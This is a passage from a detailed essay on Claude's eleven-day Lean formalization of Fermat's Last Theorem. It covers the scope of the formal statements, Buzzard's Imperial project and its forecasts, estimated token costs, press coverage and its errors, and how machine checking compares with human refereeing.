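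The argument that joins these two versions is much easier than Faltings's theorem. The numbers in the table are traces of Frobenius symmetries, and by Chebotarev's density theorem these symmetries account for every matrix that occurs. So if the traces of Frobenius agree, all traces agree. For a $2 \times 2$ matrix $A$,

$$\det A = \tfrac12\left(\operatorname{tr}(A)^2 - \operatorname{tr}(A^2)\right),$$

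so the traces also determine the determinants, unless $p = 2$, when one can't divide by 2. By the Brauer–Nesbitt theorem, traces and determinants together determine an irreducible representation up to a change of basis. Mazur's theorem supplies the irreducibility.

The audit did not establish that this argument exists in Lean, though it may well be there in some form. In an excerpt from Day 7, Claude goes through nearly the same steps while planning the proof of a card about congruent Galois representations, and works out that the card excludes $p = 2$ for this reason.

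The other difference is more serious for reuse. `ModularRepOfLevel` takes a Frey package as its input, which is a tidied solution of Fermat's equation. Nobody can apply it to the curve of conductor 33, because that curve doesn't come from such a solution. Nobody can apply it to any other curve either, since Fermat's equation has no solutions and there are no Frey packages. Now that the theorem is proved, every statement about all Frey packages is true for an empty reason, as a short made-up example shows:

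```lean
theorem anything (flt : FreyPackage → False)
    (P : FreyPackage) (q : Prop) : q :=
  (flt P).elim
```

The hypothesis `flt` is that no Frey package exists. Lean can derive any claim `q` from `flt` and a supposed package `P`, including both that the Frey curve is modular and that it isn't.

This doesn't make the proof circular, because the agents had to prove their statements about Frey packages before they could know that there were none. Proving them was the difficult part. But these statements have no consequences for any curve that exists.

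The same is true of one form of Mazur's theorem. On Xena, Buzzard describes the code as showing that no Frey curve can have a point of order $p \ge 17$. The underlying results are about objects that do exist. The agents proved that the Eisenstein quotient has only finitely many rational points, and that no elliptic curve over the rationals has a rational point of order 19. So the mathematics most worth reusing is probably in the results used to prove some of the famous theorems, rather than in the formal statements of those theorems.

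### What others can build on

Claude's assessment quotes a warning from the project's documentation that none of the restricted theorems "should be cited as a formalisation of the general classical theorem". According to the same documentation, nobody has refereed the code as mathematics. These files were internal at the time. The published repository has a shorter introduction and a file, `PROOF-PATH.md`, that states how strong the proved version of each named result is.

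The warning has practical consequences even for very similar problems. In 1987 Jean-Pierre Serre showed that conjectures of his would rule out nonzero solutions of

$$a^p + b^p = 3c^p$$

for primes $p \ge 11$, and the theorems of Wiles and Ribet are now enough for this. The argument is nearly the same as for Fermat's equation. The extra 3 contributes an exponent of 2 to the discriminant, so the prime 3 stays in the level, which falls to 6 instead of 2. There are no eigenforms at level 6 either, because the genus of $X_0(6)$ is also zero. A number theorist could make these changes on one page. In Lean, a solution of the new equation is not a Frey package, so any theorem stated for Frey packages would need a new statement. Someone, or some agent, would then have to go through its proof to find out where it used Fermat's equation.

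Buzzard's remark in Anthropic's announcement that such results are "robust enough to be built upon" is compatible with the warning, which is about which cases each theorem covers. Within the proof, a restricted theorem supports the results that depend on it as firmly as a general one would. Users can rely completely on a theorem whose Lean statement covers what they need, but if they go by the name, they may find that the theorem doesn't apply. I expect this to be common, since people who look for Ribet's theorem usually want it for a curve of their own.

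The long proof is also some evidence that the definitions are sound. Buzzard made this point on Xena about the classification of finite simple groups, where he considers a proof by far the strongest evidence that the formal statement is right. A definition of modularity that worked throughout an argument from $R = T$ to level 2 is unlikely to be badly wrong. But the proof is evidence only about the properties it uses, and it never uses a map from $X_0(N)$ to the curve.

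Nobody seems to have published another audit of the intermediate statements since September. The November run can't replace one, because its agents didn't choose the definitions in their milestones. Buzzard's overall impression is that the formalization "faithfully follows the early literature". That fits Asher's findings about the route, but it doesn't show how closely thousands of individual statements match the literature. An audit by number theorists would be most useful for the general results about modular curves and their Jacobians, which other projects are most likely to use.

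## Forecasts, human effort and cost

Until August 2026, the main attempt to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem was the Imperial project, and most accounts of Claude's proof compare the two. Spektrum's *Lean-Beweisprüfer*, a report in a German science magazine, compares £1 million and five years for the Imperial project with 11 days for Claude. Other reports give ten years instead of five. Both comparisons are imperfect because the Imperial project hadn't promised a complete proof and Anthropic hasn't said what Claude's proof cost.

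### What the Imperial project promised

Buzzard had talked since 2017 about formalizing a proof of the theorem in Lean. According to Xena, he received a £1 million grant from Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). The grant runs from October 2024 to September 2029.

When Buzzard applied in 2023, a complete formalization looked out of reach. *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, his talk from 8 April (Buzzard 2026), puts the full proof at 2,000 to 3,000 pages, while a typical formalization project then covered a few hundred pages at most. So he promised only to reduce the theorem to results that mathematicians knew by the end of the 1980s. He compares this to formalizing the two papers of Wiles and Taylor without their references. He planned to assume Mazur's theorem, for example, whereas Claude had to prove the parts it needed.

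The project also follows a different route. *A Lean formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem* (Buzzard, 2023), the project's introduction for newcomers, describes a newer proof that uses later work by Chandrashekhar Khare, Jean-Pierre Wintenberger, Mark Kisin and others. Richard Taylor designed almost all of this route. The proof still centres on a theorem of the form $R = T$, but it involves more general objects, including automorphic forms, which broadly generalize modular forms. Automorphic forms are central to the Langlands program, a set of far-reaching conjectures that many number theorists now work on.

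Buzzard wanted those objects in Lean for their own sake. He says in the talk that everyone knows the proof is fine and that the theorem has no applications. He hoped the project would produce a Mathlib that covers more of modern number theory, and a document in which readers can expand any step of the proof until they reach the axioms. The document is supposed to grow out of the project's blueprint, which divides the argument into small linked statements and explains each in ordinary mathematical language. The blueprint for the first phase has 86 pages, according to Anthropic, but it covers only the reduction, so its length is a poor guide to the size of the whole proof.

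These aims also affected the project's pace. Buzzard and his collaborators spent most of 2025 proving that a certain space of automorphic forms has finite dimension. Mathematicians had known this since the 1960s, so the project could have assumed it. Buzzard chose to prove it because he wanted the main objects involved to end up in Mathlib.

### The forecasts and their scope

In December 2023, Buzzard expected the reduction to be complete by September 2029 and hoped to get much further by then. He wrote that AI tools were "not really able to help" with the formalization, so people would do most of the work.

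Buzzard sounded less sure in *Math long resisted a digital disruption. AI is poised to change that*, a Science News feature from spring 2026. The finite-dimension theorem, finished in January, had taken so much effort that he doubted the project would meet its five-year target. By then just over 60 people had contributed accepted code, up from about 30 at the start. Buzzard hadn't yet seen any AI advance that would help him, but he thought it possible that within five years some tool would formalize the proof quickly. He also wondered whether autoformalization would "eat the literature".

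In the April talk he was "still confident" of completing the reduction by 2029, but couldn't see a path to formalizing everything by then. He added that AI optimists would predict all of it within a year. That prediction was correct, as the agents finished 131 days after the talk.

Buzzard doubted that the AI tools of 2028 could formalize the whole theorem in a week, although an AI system had just formalized a 700-page textbook in that time. He joked that if they could, he might as well spend the grant on a round-the-world cruise until then. But he argued that companies choose their targets carefully, and that in every recent success the definitions were either in Mathlib already or easy to write. Fermat's Last Theorem needs definitions that are missing from Mathlib and hard to write, and the Mathlib community had spent many months on a single hard definition, that of a Riemannian manifold.

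He had also asked an AI to define Hilbert modular forms, which his own route requires. The first attempt was wrong, the second was less wrong and the third was nearly right, but by then he thought it would be easier to write the definition himself.

The August run got past this obstacle, and two differences from Buzzard's test help to explain how. In his test, a person had to find each mistake. A colleague, Bin Dong, had asked him how to get an AI to take over that role, and in the Fermat run other agents did so, though not infallibly. Claude's definitions also had to meet a lower standard, because they only had to support one proof, while a definition in Mathlib has to suit everyone who might use it later. The model was newer too, so nobody can say how much each difference contributed.

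Buzzard had ended the talk with two challenges to people who thought AI would formalize the whole theorem. One was to formalize Mazur's theorem, whose proof requires versions of modular curves that make sense modulo primes. Claude largely met this challenge by building such curves and proving Mazur's central finiteness result, although it didn't need the theorem for all elliptic curves. The other was to define the moduli spaces of PEL abelian varieties, a large family of spaces that includes modular curves. Claude's proof needs only special cases of that definition, so it doesn't settle the second challenge.

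By 20 July, 18 days before the Fermat run began, Buzzard had changed his mind about autoformalization and considered large AI-written developments of mathematics inevitable. His Xena post from that day, *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), describes a formalization that Boris Alexeev of OpenAI had announced in late June. Alexeev had guided OpenAI's Sol model to a complete formal proof of a counterexample to a conjecture of Paul Erdős. Sol wrote 1.2 million lines in three weeks, about half as many as Mathlib's contributors had written in nine years. The code included hard theorems from global class field theory, and Buzzard recalls that formalizing this theory had "seemed like a fantasy" in 2025.

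The ten-year estimate is harder to trace. *AI仅用11天完成费马大定理形式化证明，数学证明进入机器验证时代？* (张, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, reports that Buzzard originally expected to need ten years to translate Wiles's proof into Lean. The article draws on Nature's *Anthropic AI ‘formalizes’ proof of Fermat’s last theorem in just 11 days* (2026) and doesn't date the estimate. It also describes the project loosely, since Buzzard's team was not translating Wiles's own argument. The estimate makes most sense if it was for a complete proof. Ten years from the start of the grant would be 2034, which leaves five years to formalize the older results after the promised reduction. That reading is consistent with everything else Buzzard said before June 2026.

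### Eleven days against ten years

Ten years is about 330 times as long as eleven days, but this ratio compares a forecast with a result, so it does not show that Claude worked 330 times as fast as mathematicians.

Dozens of agents worked at once, around the clock. Between 24 and 99 agents working for the full 260 hours would have put in 6,200 to 26,000 hours. A person who works 1,800 hours a year would need between three and a half and fourteen years to work that many hours. An hour of an agent's time is not equivalent to an hour of a mathematician's, and the Imperial project had many contributors, most of whom presumably had other jobs. But the calculation shows how much the calendar time depends on the number of workers, and a mathematics department can't hire 60 specialists to work day and night for two weeks.

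The agents also started with Mathlib and files adapted from earlier human projects, which had taken people years to build. Claude may have benefited from human work through its training as well. *A Lean formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem* says that one reason for the project is that its code could serve as training data for AI, but Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude was trained on it. The eleven days also exclude the failed attempts, which left some usable code.

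Something similar had happened on a smaller scale in 2025. Alex Kontorovich and Terence Tao had spent 18 months working to formalize a strong form of the prime number theorem, and in July they announced that progress had slowed. In September, according to Science News, the company Math, Inc. said its system Gauss had finished the job in three weeks. The three weeks and the 18 months are not directly comparable, because Gauss completed only what the human team had left unfinished.

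Claude proved more than the Imperial project had promised, since it also formalized the older results. But its code did not have to be readable or meet Mathlib's standards, and those requirements account for much of the Imperial team's work in 2025. If Buzzard had wanted only a valid proof of the reduction as soon as possible, he would have skipped that year's main theorem.

Even so, the forecasts were wrong. In April, the person who had thought hardest about formalizing this theorem saw no path to a complete proof before 2030, and by September he had compiled one. Code quality and the number of agents don't affect this comparison, because his forecast was about whether a complete formal proof would exist.

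### What six billion tokens would cost

The run produced six billion output tokens, or about 203,000 for each theorem in the final proof, roughly the length of a long novel. The average is about 10,700 tokens per result if local lemmas are also counted, and about 460 tokens per line, including boilerplate.

The Next Web turned the total into money. Claude Fable 5.1, the public model that Anthropic considers roughly comparable, costs $50 per million output tokens. The run used 6,000 million, so the output would cost

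$$6{,}000 \times \$50 = \$300{,}000.$$

That is about $10 per theorem, or a little over two cents per line. The 700-page textbook cost about 77 cents a line to formalize. According to Buzzard's talk, the Archon group in Beijing spent $2,000 on two research-level lemmas, which took 12,000 lines of Lean, or 17 cents a line.

Lines are a poor unit because the Fermat code is so repetitive. Pages of source mathematics are somewhat better:

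| Project | Pages | Cost | Cost per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebraic combinatorics textbook | 700 | $100,000 | about $140 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 2,000–3,000 | $300,000 | $100–150 |

The table also bears on Buzzard's joke. At the textbook's rate, 2,000 to 3,000 pages would take three to four weeks and cost between $290,000 and $430,000. Anyone who had made that naive extrapolation in April would have been close on cost and wrong by a factor of two or three on time. The agreement is partly luck, since the two texts differ greatly in difficulty and the Fermat figure covers only output.

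The cost of input tokens is the largest unknown. Whenever an agent runs a command or compiles a file, the model has to process the result together with what came before, so over a long job an agent reads far more tokens than it writes. Providers charge less for input, especially for text the model has recently processed. If the agents read 50 tokens for every token they wrote, and each token read cost one-fiftieth as much as a token written, the input would cost another $300,000. The real ratio could be much lower or higher.

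The estimate also omits the failed attempts, the computers that compiled the Lean files, and the salaries of the people who built Prove2Me and the harness. However, $50 is a retail price, and Anthropic pays less than that to run its own model.

Buzzard wondered on Xena whether Anthropic had spent more than his £1 million grant. Xataka On's *Mathematicians Took 300 Years to Prove Fermat's Last Theorem* gives the grant as nearly $1.2 million, four times the estimate for the output tokens. The costs omitted from that estimate would have to total about $900,000 to close the gap. Salaries and earlier attempts might add that much, but the eleven-day run alone probably cost less than the grant.

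The run is better compared with the part of the grant spent by mid-August than with the full grant. The project was then less than two years into its five, so at an even rate it would have spent about £375,000, or roughly $450,000. That money also paid for work with other aims, such as definitions for Mathlib. The costs of the two efforts therefore seem to be of the same order of magnitude, and the efforts differ far less in cost than in time.

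The price is likely to fall. At $50 per million tokens, the output of the November run would cost $100,000, although the agents in that run had a head start.

### What is left for people to do

Buzzard calls it "a naive reaction" to think that he no longer has any work to do. He accepts on Xena that Claude's proof achieves some of the aims of his grant and goes much further than the reduction he promised. In a narrow sense it even makes the reduction trivial, as this short example shows:

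```lean
example (flt : FermatLastTheorem) (Known1980s : Prop) :
    Known1980s → FermatLastTheorem :=
  fun _ => flt
```

Once there is a proof `flt` of the theorem, any statement implies it, even one unrelated to number theory, because the proof doesn't use the assumption. So the value of a formal reduction now lies entirely in the steps from 1980s mathematics to the theorem, and in whether people can follow and reuse them.

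Buzzard's promises to EPSRC included work on Mathlib, which continues, and an explorable document, which he still intends to build and describes as perhaps the most important part. He doubts that Anthropic will make such a document, because he expects the company to consider its job done and because it didn't formalize the modern proof. Anthropic did publish a written walk-through and web pages for browsing the code, but these explain the 1995 argument.

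In April the document was not yet ready. Buzzard had given lectures reducing Fermat's Last Theorem to statements from the 1980s and one modularity lifting theorem. He planned to prove the lifting theorem informally in three more lectures, after which he or his PhD student Andrew Yang would start on the Lean version. He wanted a blueprint that clearly explained the whole reduction by the end of 2026. He imagined readers opening and closing parts of the proof, but the existing software couldn't do this or even connect the graphs of two chapters.

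The project kept its code up to date in the weeks after the announcement, but by then humans were no longer doing all the work. In July, Buzzard needed a Lean development of finite flat group schemes. He gave some classic papers to Fable and ChatGPT, had them write an exposition together, and passed it to the company Logos for autoformalization. Logos soon reported an explicit counterexample to one of the claims. The exposition had described a standard construction wrongly, and Buzzard had missed the error when he read it, as he recounts in Xena's July post. He then corrected the text. So even before Claude's proof, he was spending some of his time deciding what the machines should formalize and correcting their source texts.

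Another remaining job is stating theorems. On 13 August, the Fermat agents' seventh day, Buzzard published *The Annals Challenge* on Xena. A team of postdocs, paid from a separate grant, had written Lean statements of 50 theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, covering around 20% of the papers it had published since 2020. The team had to build many new definitions for these statements, and it also got those definitions into Mathlib. Buzzard challenged other people to state more theorems.

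Stating a typical recent theorem in number theory in Lean is much harder than stating Fermat's Last Theorem, because someone has to define several layers of objects first. AI systems can now draft these definitions, but a specialist still has to confirm that they match the field's usage, and few people know both the mathematics and Lean well enough to do that.

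## What mathematicians and the press said

Few people know both Lean and the number theory behind Wiles's proof, so most of those who commented on Claude's formalization couldn't judge the code and relied on what Anthropic and Buzzard had written about it. Their comments still show what specialists had expected and which parts of the result they cared about.

### Buzzard's two answers

Buzzard had examined the proof more closely than the other mathematicians the press quoted. Anthropic gave him early access, and he had compiled the code before the announcement. He wrote on Xena that he first took the company's email, titled "End-to-end Lean formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem", for the work of a crank. It reached him at a music festival in Wales, where he had very little phone reception, and he didn't recognize the sender. He realized his mistake a week later, while going through nearly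 1,000 unread emails.

In his post, he writes that the work adds "essentially nothing" to mathematics, because as far as he can tell the code just follows the early literature on the proof. But he is excited about what it shows about autoformalization. If AI agents can formalize thousands of pages in eleven days, he expects them to start formalizing new research as mathematicians produce it. He especially wants this in the Langlands program, where he worries about the state of the literature. Some papers in his field assume results that are "known to the experts", and a formalization would show exactly what they assume.

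These answers are compatible. Hardly anyone doubted Fermat's Last Theorem, so a check of its proof was unlikely to change anyone's mind. Buzzard used to be 99.9% sure of the proof and is now 100% sure, according to 张. Such a check could be much more useful for a proof that specialists are unsure about.

Number theorists had little interest in improvements to Wiles's proof even before AI could formalize anything of this size. A 2019 column in Quanta Magazine recalls that in 2017 two logicians each mentioned ways to enhance the proof and said that some of their colleagues were surprised by how little number theorists cared. The columnist thought the suggestions were valid but largely irrelevant to number theory, and blamed the misunderstanding on the theorem's simple statement, which hides what number theorists value in the proof. Someone who shares this view would probably find Buzzard's "essentially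 nothing" obvious.

Buzzard had a grant to formalize the same theorem, which gave him a reason to play down Anthropic's result and stress the work that remains. But he held much the same view before the run. In the spring, Science News wrote of his project, "Resolving the problem isn't the point."

He also has an interest on the other side, because he has spent years promoting Lean and benefits if people take formalization seriously. Fortune (2026) called Lean his "career project", although de Moura created it. Still, because he had doubts in April, his enthusiasm carries more weight than it would if he had always been optimistic.

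In the Fortune article, published in July, Buzzard said that AI couldn't yet create a delicate 150-page proof, because language models tend to bridge gaps with plausible-sounding filler. Lean rejects such filler, which solved that problem in the Fermat run. But the agents were following a published proof, so the run didn't test whether AI could create such a proof itself.

Anthropic's announcement included two statements from Buzzard, both about autoformalization. Neither includes his view that the work adds essentially nothing to mathematics, but the company makes a similar point itself. Buzzard called the work an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement". He attributed the figure of eleven days to Anthropic's researchers because he could compile the code but couldn't tell from it how long it took to write.

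### Kontorovich and Manners

In 张's Chinese report, Alex Kontorovich, a number theorist at Rutgers University, says he was completely stunned that a machine could turn the work of human mathematicians into an unassailable proof 13 million lines long.

In *The Shape of Math To Come*, Kontorovich (2025) had already set out how AI and formalization might change mathematical research. He also works with Buzzard on extending Lean's library, and in 2025 he saw Gauss finish the formalization that he and Tao had started. Someone with that background might have expected a result like Claude's, so his astonishment is good evidence that the scale was surprising. It isn't evidence about the quality of the code, because 张 doesn't say that Kontorovich had looked at it.

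According to 张, Frederick Manners of the University of California, San Diego, imagined a kind of magic that would take any paper from a preprint server and either confirm the proof or point to the mistake. Manners knows what formalization involves, because Tao had organized volunteers to formalize a theorem that he and Manners had proved with Tim Gowers and Ben Green. The Fermat run is only indirect evidence that such a tool is close, because Claude worked from an exposition of a proof that experts had accepted for three decades. Manners's tool would have to handle papers that are badly explained or wrong, and tell a false claim from a true one that it had failed to prove.

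Buzzard's comparison with an earlier formalization is more useful for judging the achievement. In February, an AI-assisted project formalized Maryna Viazovska's results on the densest ways to pack spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. Buzzard said that Fermat's Last Theorem might be an order of magnitude harder to formalize. This is a rough judgement, but he knows what the Fermat formalization requires.

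Anthropic, The Next Web and 张 don't quote Wiles, Taylor, Ribet or Mazur, whose theorems make up much of the argument. Buzzard and Kontorovich are number theorists, but also among the best-known advocates of formalization. Number theorists who don't use Lean may agree more with the Quanta column than with Kontorovich.

### Shocked or unmoved?

On 9 September, five days after the announcement, two writers described the reaction in opposite terms. Bailey (2026), in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*, wrote that the news had "shocked the mathematical community". *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the long-running theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, said that the formalization "hardly caused a stir".

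Bailey contrasts the result with earlier expectations, writing that researchers hadn't foreseen a computer-checked proof any time soon and that Buzzard's team had expected to need at least five years. This is broadly right, but he exaggerates the contrast by saying that the team had started "just a few weeks ago", when it started in 2024. The only mathematician he quotes on the result is Buzzard, whose statements are admiring rather than shocked. Bailey also quotes Tao at length, but from an interview that Tao gave before the announcement.

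People's surprise probably also depended on how recently they had revised their expectations. In May 2025, Buzzard (2025) wrote in *accelerating FLT (with tactics or AI)*, a thread in Lean's chat archive, that people continually asked him how to speed up his project. Writing more ordinary mathematics, stating more theorems with `sorry` and setting more tasks had worked so far, because this got other people involved. By July 2026 he considered large AI-written formalizations inevitable. Mathematicians who had followed AI closely that summer had less reason to be shocked in September than those whose views were a year old.

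The Computational Complexity post mentions Fermat's Last Theorem in passing, to illustrate that people no longer need to write Lean code themselves. It appeared on 9 September, the day after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. That problem had been open, whereas everyone already knew that Fermat's Last Theorem was true. None of the 29 comments on the post mentions Fermat. Most are about Navier–Stokes, Lean or whether AI might settle the P versus NP problem, and several concern a dispute between OpenAI and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been working on the Navier–Stokes equations.

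Both impressions can be accurate, because a result can overturn a forecast and still lose most people's attention when a bigger one arrives four days later. But "hardly caused a stir" understates the press coverage, since Nature, New Scientist and newspapers in several countries reported on the formalization.

### Doubts about the point of the exercise

Some readers questioned whether the project was worth its cost. In the Hacker News discussion that jlebar opened, one commenter suspected that the estimated $300,000 was a small part of a budget of $100 million or more, spent on failed attempts that "conveniently don't get mentioned". Anthropic did mention its failed attempts at this theorem, though the estimate leaves them out. Another commenter argued that a fair price should include part of the billions spent building the model. Including that money makes sense when judging whether AI is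 a good investment overall, but most of it would have been spent without the Fermat run.

Writing for a popular audience in *AI ‘proves’ Fermat’s Last Theorem!*, Spencer also asks why anyone would spend what was surely hundreds of thousands of dollars on something we already knew. He answers that the real goal was to show that a swarm of agents could coordinate on a very demanding intellectual project. If so, the theorem served mainly as a test, which was persuasive partly because people had spent many years on the theorem.

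In an essay written in July, before the run, the mathematician Collas (2026) asks more broadly who can check what AI companies claim. He considers mathematics unusually well placed because a proof "answers to no one's permission", but also unusually exposed because nobody has ever put a value on the slow work through which mathematicians come to share an understanding. Claude's proof illustrates both points. Anyone with a large enough computer can check it, whatever they think of Anthropic. But running the check shows them that the theorem is true and very little about why, which Buzzard's planned document is meant to explain.

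### Formalization or discovery?

Anthropic's description, "the first complete computer-checked proof", is correct, but readers could easily miss "computer-checked" and conclude that Claude had found the first proof.

Several writers took care not to suggest that Claude had found a new proof. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic uses Claude to formalize proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) appeared on the day of the announcement and correctly used "formalize" in its title. New Scientist's headline also used "formalised", as reproduced in WorldPing's *Fermat's last theorem formalised by AI agents in just 11 days*. Spencer puts "proves" in quotation marks and begins by explaining that the agents didn't start from scratch.

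A Korean forum post, *페르마의 마지막 정리, Claude가 11일 만에 Lean으로 작성한 첫 컴퓨터 검증 증명* (2026), has the clearest title, and adds in brackets that this is not the discovery of a new proof. The post contrasts the formalization with an earlier discovery by Claude about the Riemann zeta function, which raised the proven lower bound on the share of zeros that lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.25%.

Other headlines blurred the difference between proving the theorem and formalizing it. *Η AI έβαλε τέλος σε έναν μαθηματικό εφιάλτη 358 ετών* (Nikitas, 2026), a Greek news report, announces that AI has ended a 358-year mathematical nightmare. This is mistaken, because the 358 years run from around 1637, when Fermat wrote his note, to 1995, when Wiles published his proof. The second half of the headline correctly says that Claude formalized the theorem.

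*Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* (Udinmwen, 2026) correctly describes the work as a formalization, but its summary says that Claude turned a "350-year-old, 129-page proof" into 13 million lines of code. The proof was 31 years old. The page count is also misleading because it excludes the literature that the two papers cite. This inflates the de Bruijn factor, the ratio of a formal proof's length to that of its human original. Dividing 13 million lines by 129 pages gives about 100,000 lines per page. Using Buzzard's estimate of 2,000 to 3,000 pages for the full argument gives about 4,300 to 6,500 lines per page, which is still high but roughly twenty times lower.

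A few smaller errors are also worth correcting:

- The Next Web's headline describes Buzzard as paid to prove the theorem "by hand". His grant is for a formalization in Lean.
- The same article says that human input during the run was two sentences, but Anthropic quotes those two only as examples.
- 张 compares the 13 million lines to 160 novels, or about 81,000 lines per novel. A typical novel has roughly that many words, so someone probably counted each line as one word. The code would fill many more than 160 novels.
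- Science News, writing before the run, dates the final version of Wiles's proof to 1998. It was in print in 1995.

The Next Web makes a more important mistake when it confuses verification with discovery, which it otherwise keeps well apart. It recalls an argument by Gowers that the widely quoted AI breakthroughs are counterexamples rather than proofs, and presents Claude's formalization as what Gowers said had not happened. But Gowers was discussing what AI had discovered, and Claude was formalizing a proof that people had found. The article itself says in the next paragraph that the work is not new mathematics.

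## Machine checking and human refereeing

For thirty years, mathematicians trusted Wiles's proof because other mathematicians had read it. A journal sends a submitted proof to referees who specialize in the subject. They read the argument, ask the author about steps they can't follow, and advise the editors on whether the result is correct and worth publishing.

### The error of 1993

Wiles announced his proof on 23 June 1993, in the last of three lectures in Cambridge. Few people in the audience could have judged it on the spot. Buzzard, then a second-year graduate student, recalls on Xena that he found the first lecture "completely incomprehensible" and skipped the other two. Several mathematicians then began checking the argument in detail. About two months later, according to Anthropic's announcement, one of them asked Wiles a question that exposed a serious gap.

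The gap was in the proof of $R = T$, the claim that every suitable lift comes from a modular form. Wiles had reduced this claim to a comparison of two numbers. One is the size of a finite group, called a Selmer group, attached to the deformation ring $R$. The other measures congruences between modular forms. The first number is always at least as large as the second, and $R = T$ if they are equal, so Wiles needed an upper bound on the size of the Selmer group. He tried to get it from an Euler system, a family of linked objects that each limit what the group can contain, but his construction didn't work.

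In December 1993 Wiles announced that the calculation of the bound was not yet complete. Some of his results didn't depend on it, including the new result that infinitely many elliptic curves, no two of them isomorphic even over the complex numbers, are modular. Experts had to read the proofs to work out which theorems still held. In a Lean project, the dependency graph would show this immediately.

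Wiles tried to repair the construction, first alone and then with Taylor. He was close to giving up when, on 19 September 1994, he realized that an approach he had abandoned would work. That approach led to the argument with auxiliary primes, which made the Euler system unnecessary. The two manuscripts were ready by late October.

The referees caught this error before publication, so the episode is at least as good an argument for careful refereeing as for formal verification. Live Science presents it as the kind of problem that formal verification is meant to prevent. A formalization would also have exposed the gap, but with the tools of 1993 it would have taken far longer than two months.

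Gaps that readers miss are a better argument for machine checking. A very old one is in the first proposition of Euclid's *Elements*, which constructs a triangle with three equal sides. Euclid draws two circles, each centred on one end of a line segment and passing through the other end, and uses a point where they cross. His axioms don't guarantee that such a point exists. If the ends are $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$, the circles cross at

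$$\left(\tfrac12,\ \pm\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),$$

and in a plane that contains only points with rational coordinates, they never meet. The picture makes the crossing look so obvious that a reader can easily supply the missing assumption without noticing. David Hilbert gave a complete set of axioms for Euclid's geometry in 1899. In modern research, familiarity can have the same effect as the picture. If a trusted author gives a technical argument that resembles others known to work, people may never check it line by line.

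### Kepler's conjecture and 99% certainty

Referees sometimes can't finish checking a proof. The Kepler conjecture is the claim that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the usual supermarket stack of oranges. In the early 1990s, Thomas Hales found that one could prove it by minimizing a function of 150 variables. He and his student Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998. According to Bailey, it consisted of 250 pages of notes and three gigabytes of computer code, data and results.

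The *Annals of Mathematics* hesitated over the proof but eventually accepted it. 张 reports that, after four years, the reviewers could say only that they were "99% certain". They had found no error, but they couldn't check all the computer calculations.

For a single theorem, 99% sounds reassuring. But mathematicians build on one another's results, and small doubts add up. If a proof relies on 50 earlier results and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is

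$$0.99^{50} \approx 61\%.$$

At 99.9% each, it would be 95%. The Simons Foundation describes a "trust bottleneck" in which researchers can't personally verify every result they need, so they rely on authors they know and journals they trust.

Hales responded by starting Flyspeck, a collaboration to check the proof with the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle. It ran from 2003 to 2014. The formal proof took nearly three times as long as the refereeing, but it covered the calculations that the referees had been unable to check.

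Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture also took about four years to be fully accepted, according to 张, but it involved no comparable amount of computation. Mathematicians needed much of that time to understand the argument. With a Lean check, they could have known sooner that the proof was correct, but they would still have had to study it to learn why.

### What referees and Lean each check

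A Lean check is much stricter than refereeing, but it covers fewer questions.

| Question | Referees | Lean | The Fermat proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does every step follow? | they check what looks doubtful and trust much of the rest | checks every step | yes, from the axioms up |
| Are the cited results correct? | they usually rely on earlier publications | only if they are formalized too | yes, the proof assumes none of them |
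| Is the statement the intended one? | they judge this as they read | no check | yes, and a reader can confirm it from one line |
| Is the result new? | they compare it with the literature | no check | no |
| Is it important? | they give an opinion | no check | mathematicians settled this long ago |
| Does the proof explain why the result is true? | they can ask for a clearer explanation | no check | the 1995 exposition does, the code hardly |

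Claude's proof differs most from an ordinary paper in the second row, but a formalization doesn't have to be this complete. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, an experimental collection of AI-formalized papers, includes "megatheorems", its term for large results that the papers cite. The Lean kernel accepts the formalizations, which contain no `sorry`, but Google DeepMind warns that people still need to verify how they state these theorems. If a formalization assumes a cited theorem without proving it and states it too strongly, the kernel could accept a proof that depends on something false.

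Kontorovich learned the limits of formal checking as editor of the journal *Experimental Mathematics*. He told the Simons Foundation that journals assess whether a paper is correct and whether it is interesting, and that Lean checks only correctness. For example, Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 is 35, which is correct but not interesting.

A proof can also be correct but fall short on other things referees look for. In October, First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) had about 30 experts referee AI solutions to ten unpublished research problems. They gave separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution, which is whether a solution credits the right sources. A Lean check could replace only the correctness score.

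### What the check added for Fermat

By 2026 the evidence for Wiles's proof included much more than its referees' reports. Mathematicians had taught it, extended it to all elliptic curves over the rationals, applied its methods to other equations and found a newer route to the theorem. They would very probably have found any error in the central argument during this work, so most number theorists were already certain, and Buzzard's confidence only had to rise from 99.9% to the 100% that 张 reports.

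The check probably added the most confidence in the older literature. For thirty years mathematicians had concentrated on Wiles's new ideas, and fewer had reason to reread every paper he cited. Buzzard writes on Xena that formalization has made him "more paranoid about the mathematical literature than most", so his remaining doubt may well have been about such papers. Claude's proof removes that doubt as far as the theorem is concerned.

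The Lean kernel's check doesn't certify the source papers. If the agents had found a faulty lemma in one of them, they could have proved a corrected version and carried on, and the kernel would have accepted the result. Number theorists would learn more from a list of the places where the agents had to repair or replace a printed argument than from knowing that the final proof passed.

### Results "known to the experts"

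Buzzard expects larger gains from checking recent research. If specialists are 90% sure that a paper is correct, the chance of an error is 10%, compared with the 0.1% he once estimated for the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Fewer people have usually studied a recent paper, too.

His worry is much older than Claude's proof. In a 2019 article for the online magazine Plus, he argued that the standard of proof in research mathematics might be lower than mathematicians like to believe. He is particularly concerned about papers that use results "known to the experts". Such a result may have a complete proof that nobody has written down. Or an author may have proved a special case and remarked that the general case is similar, and later authors may have used the general case without working it out.

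Lean makes people choose between proving such a result and openly assuming it. This made-up example takes the second option:

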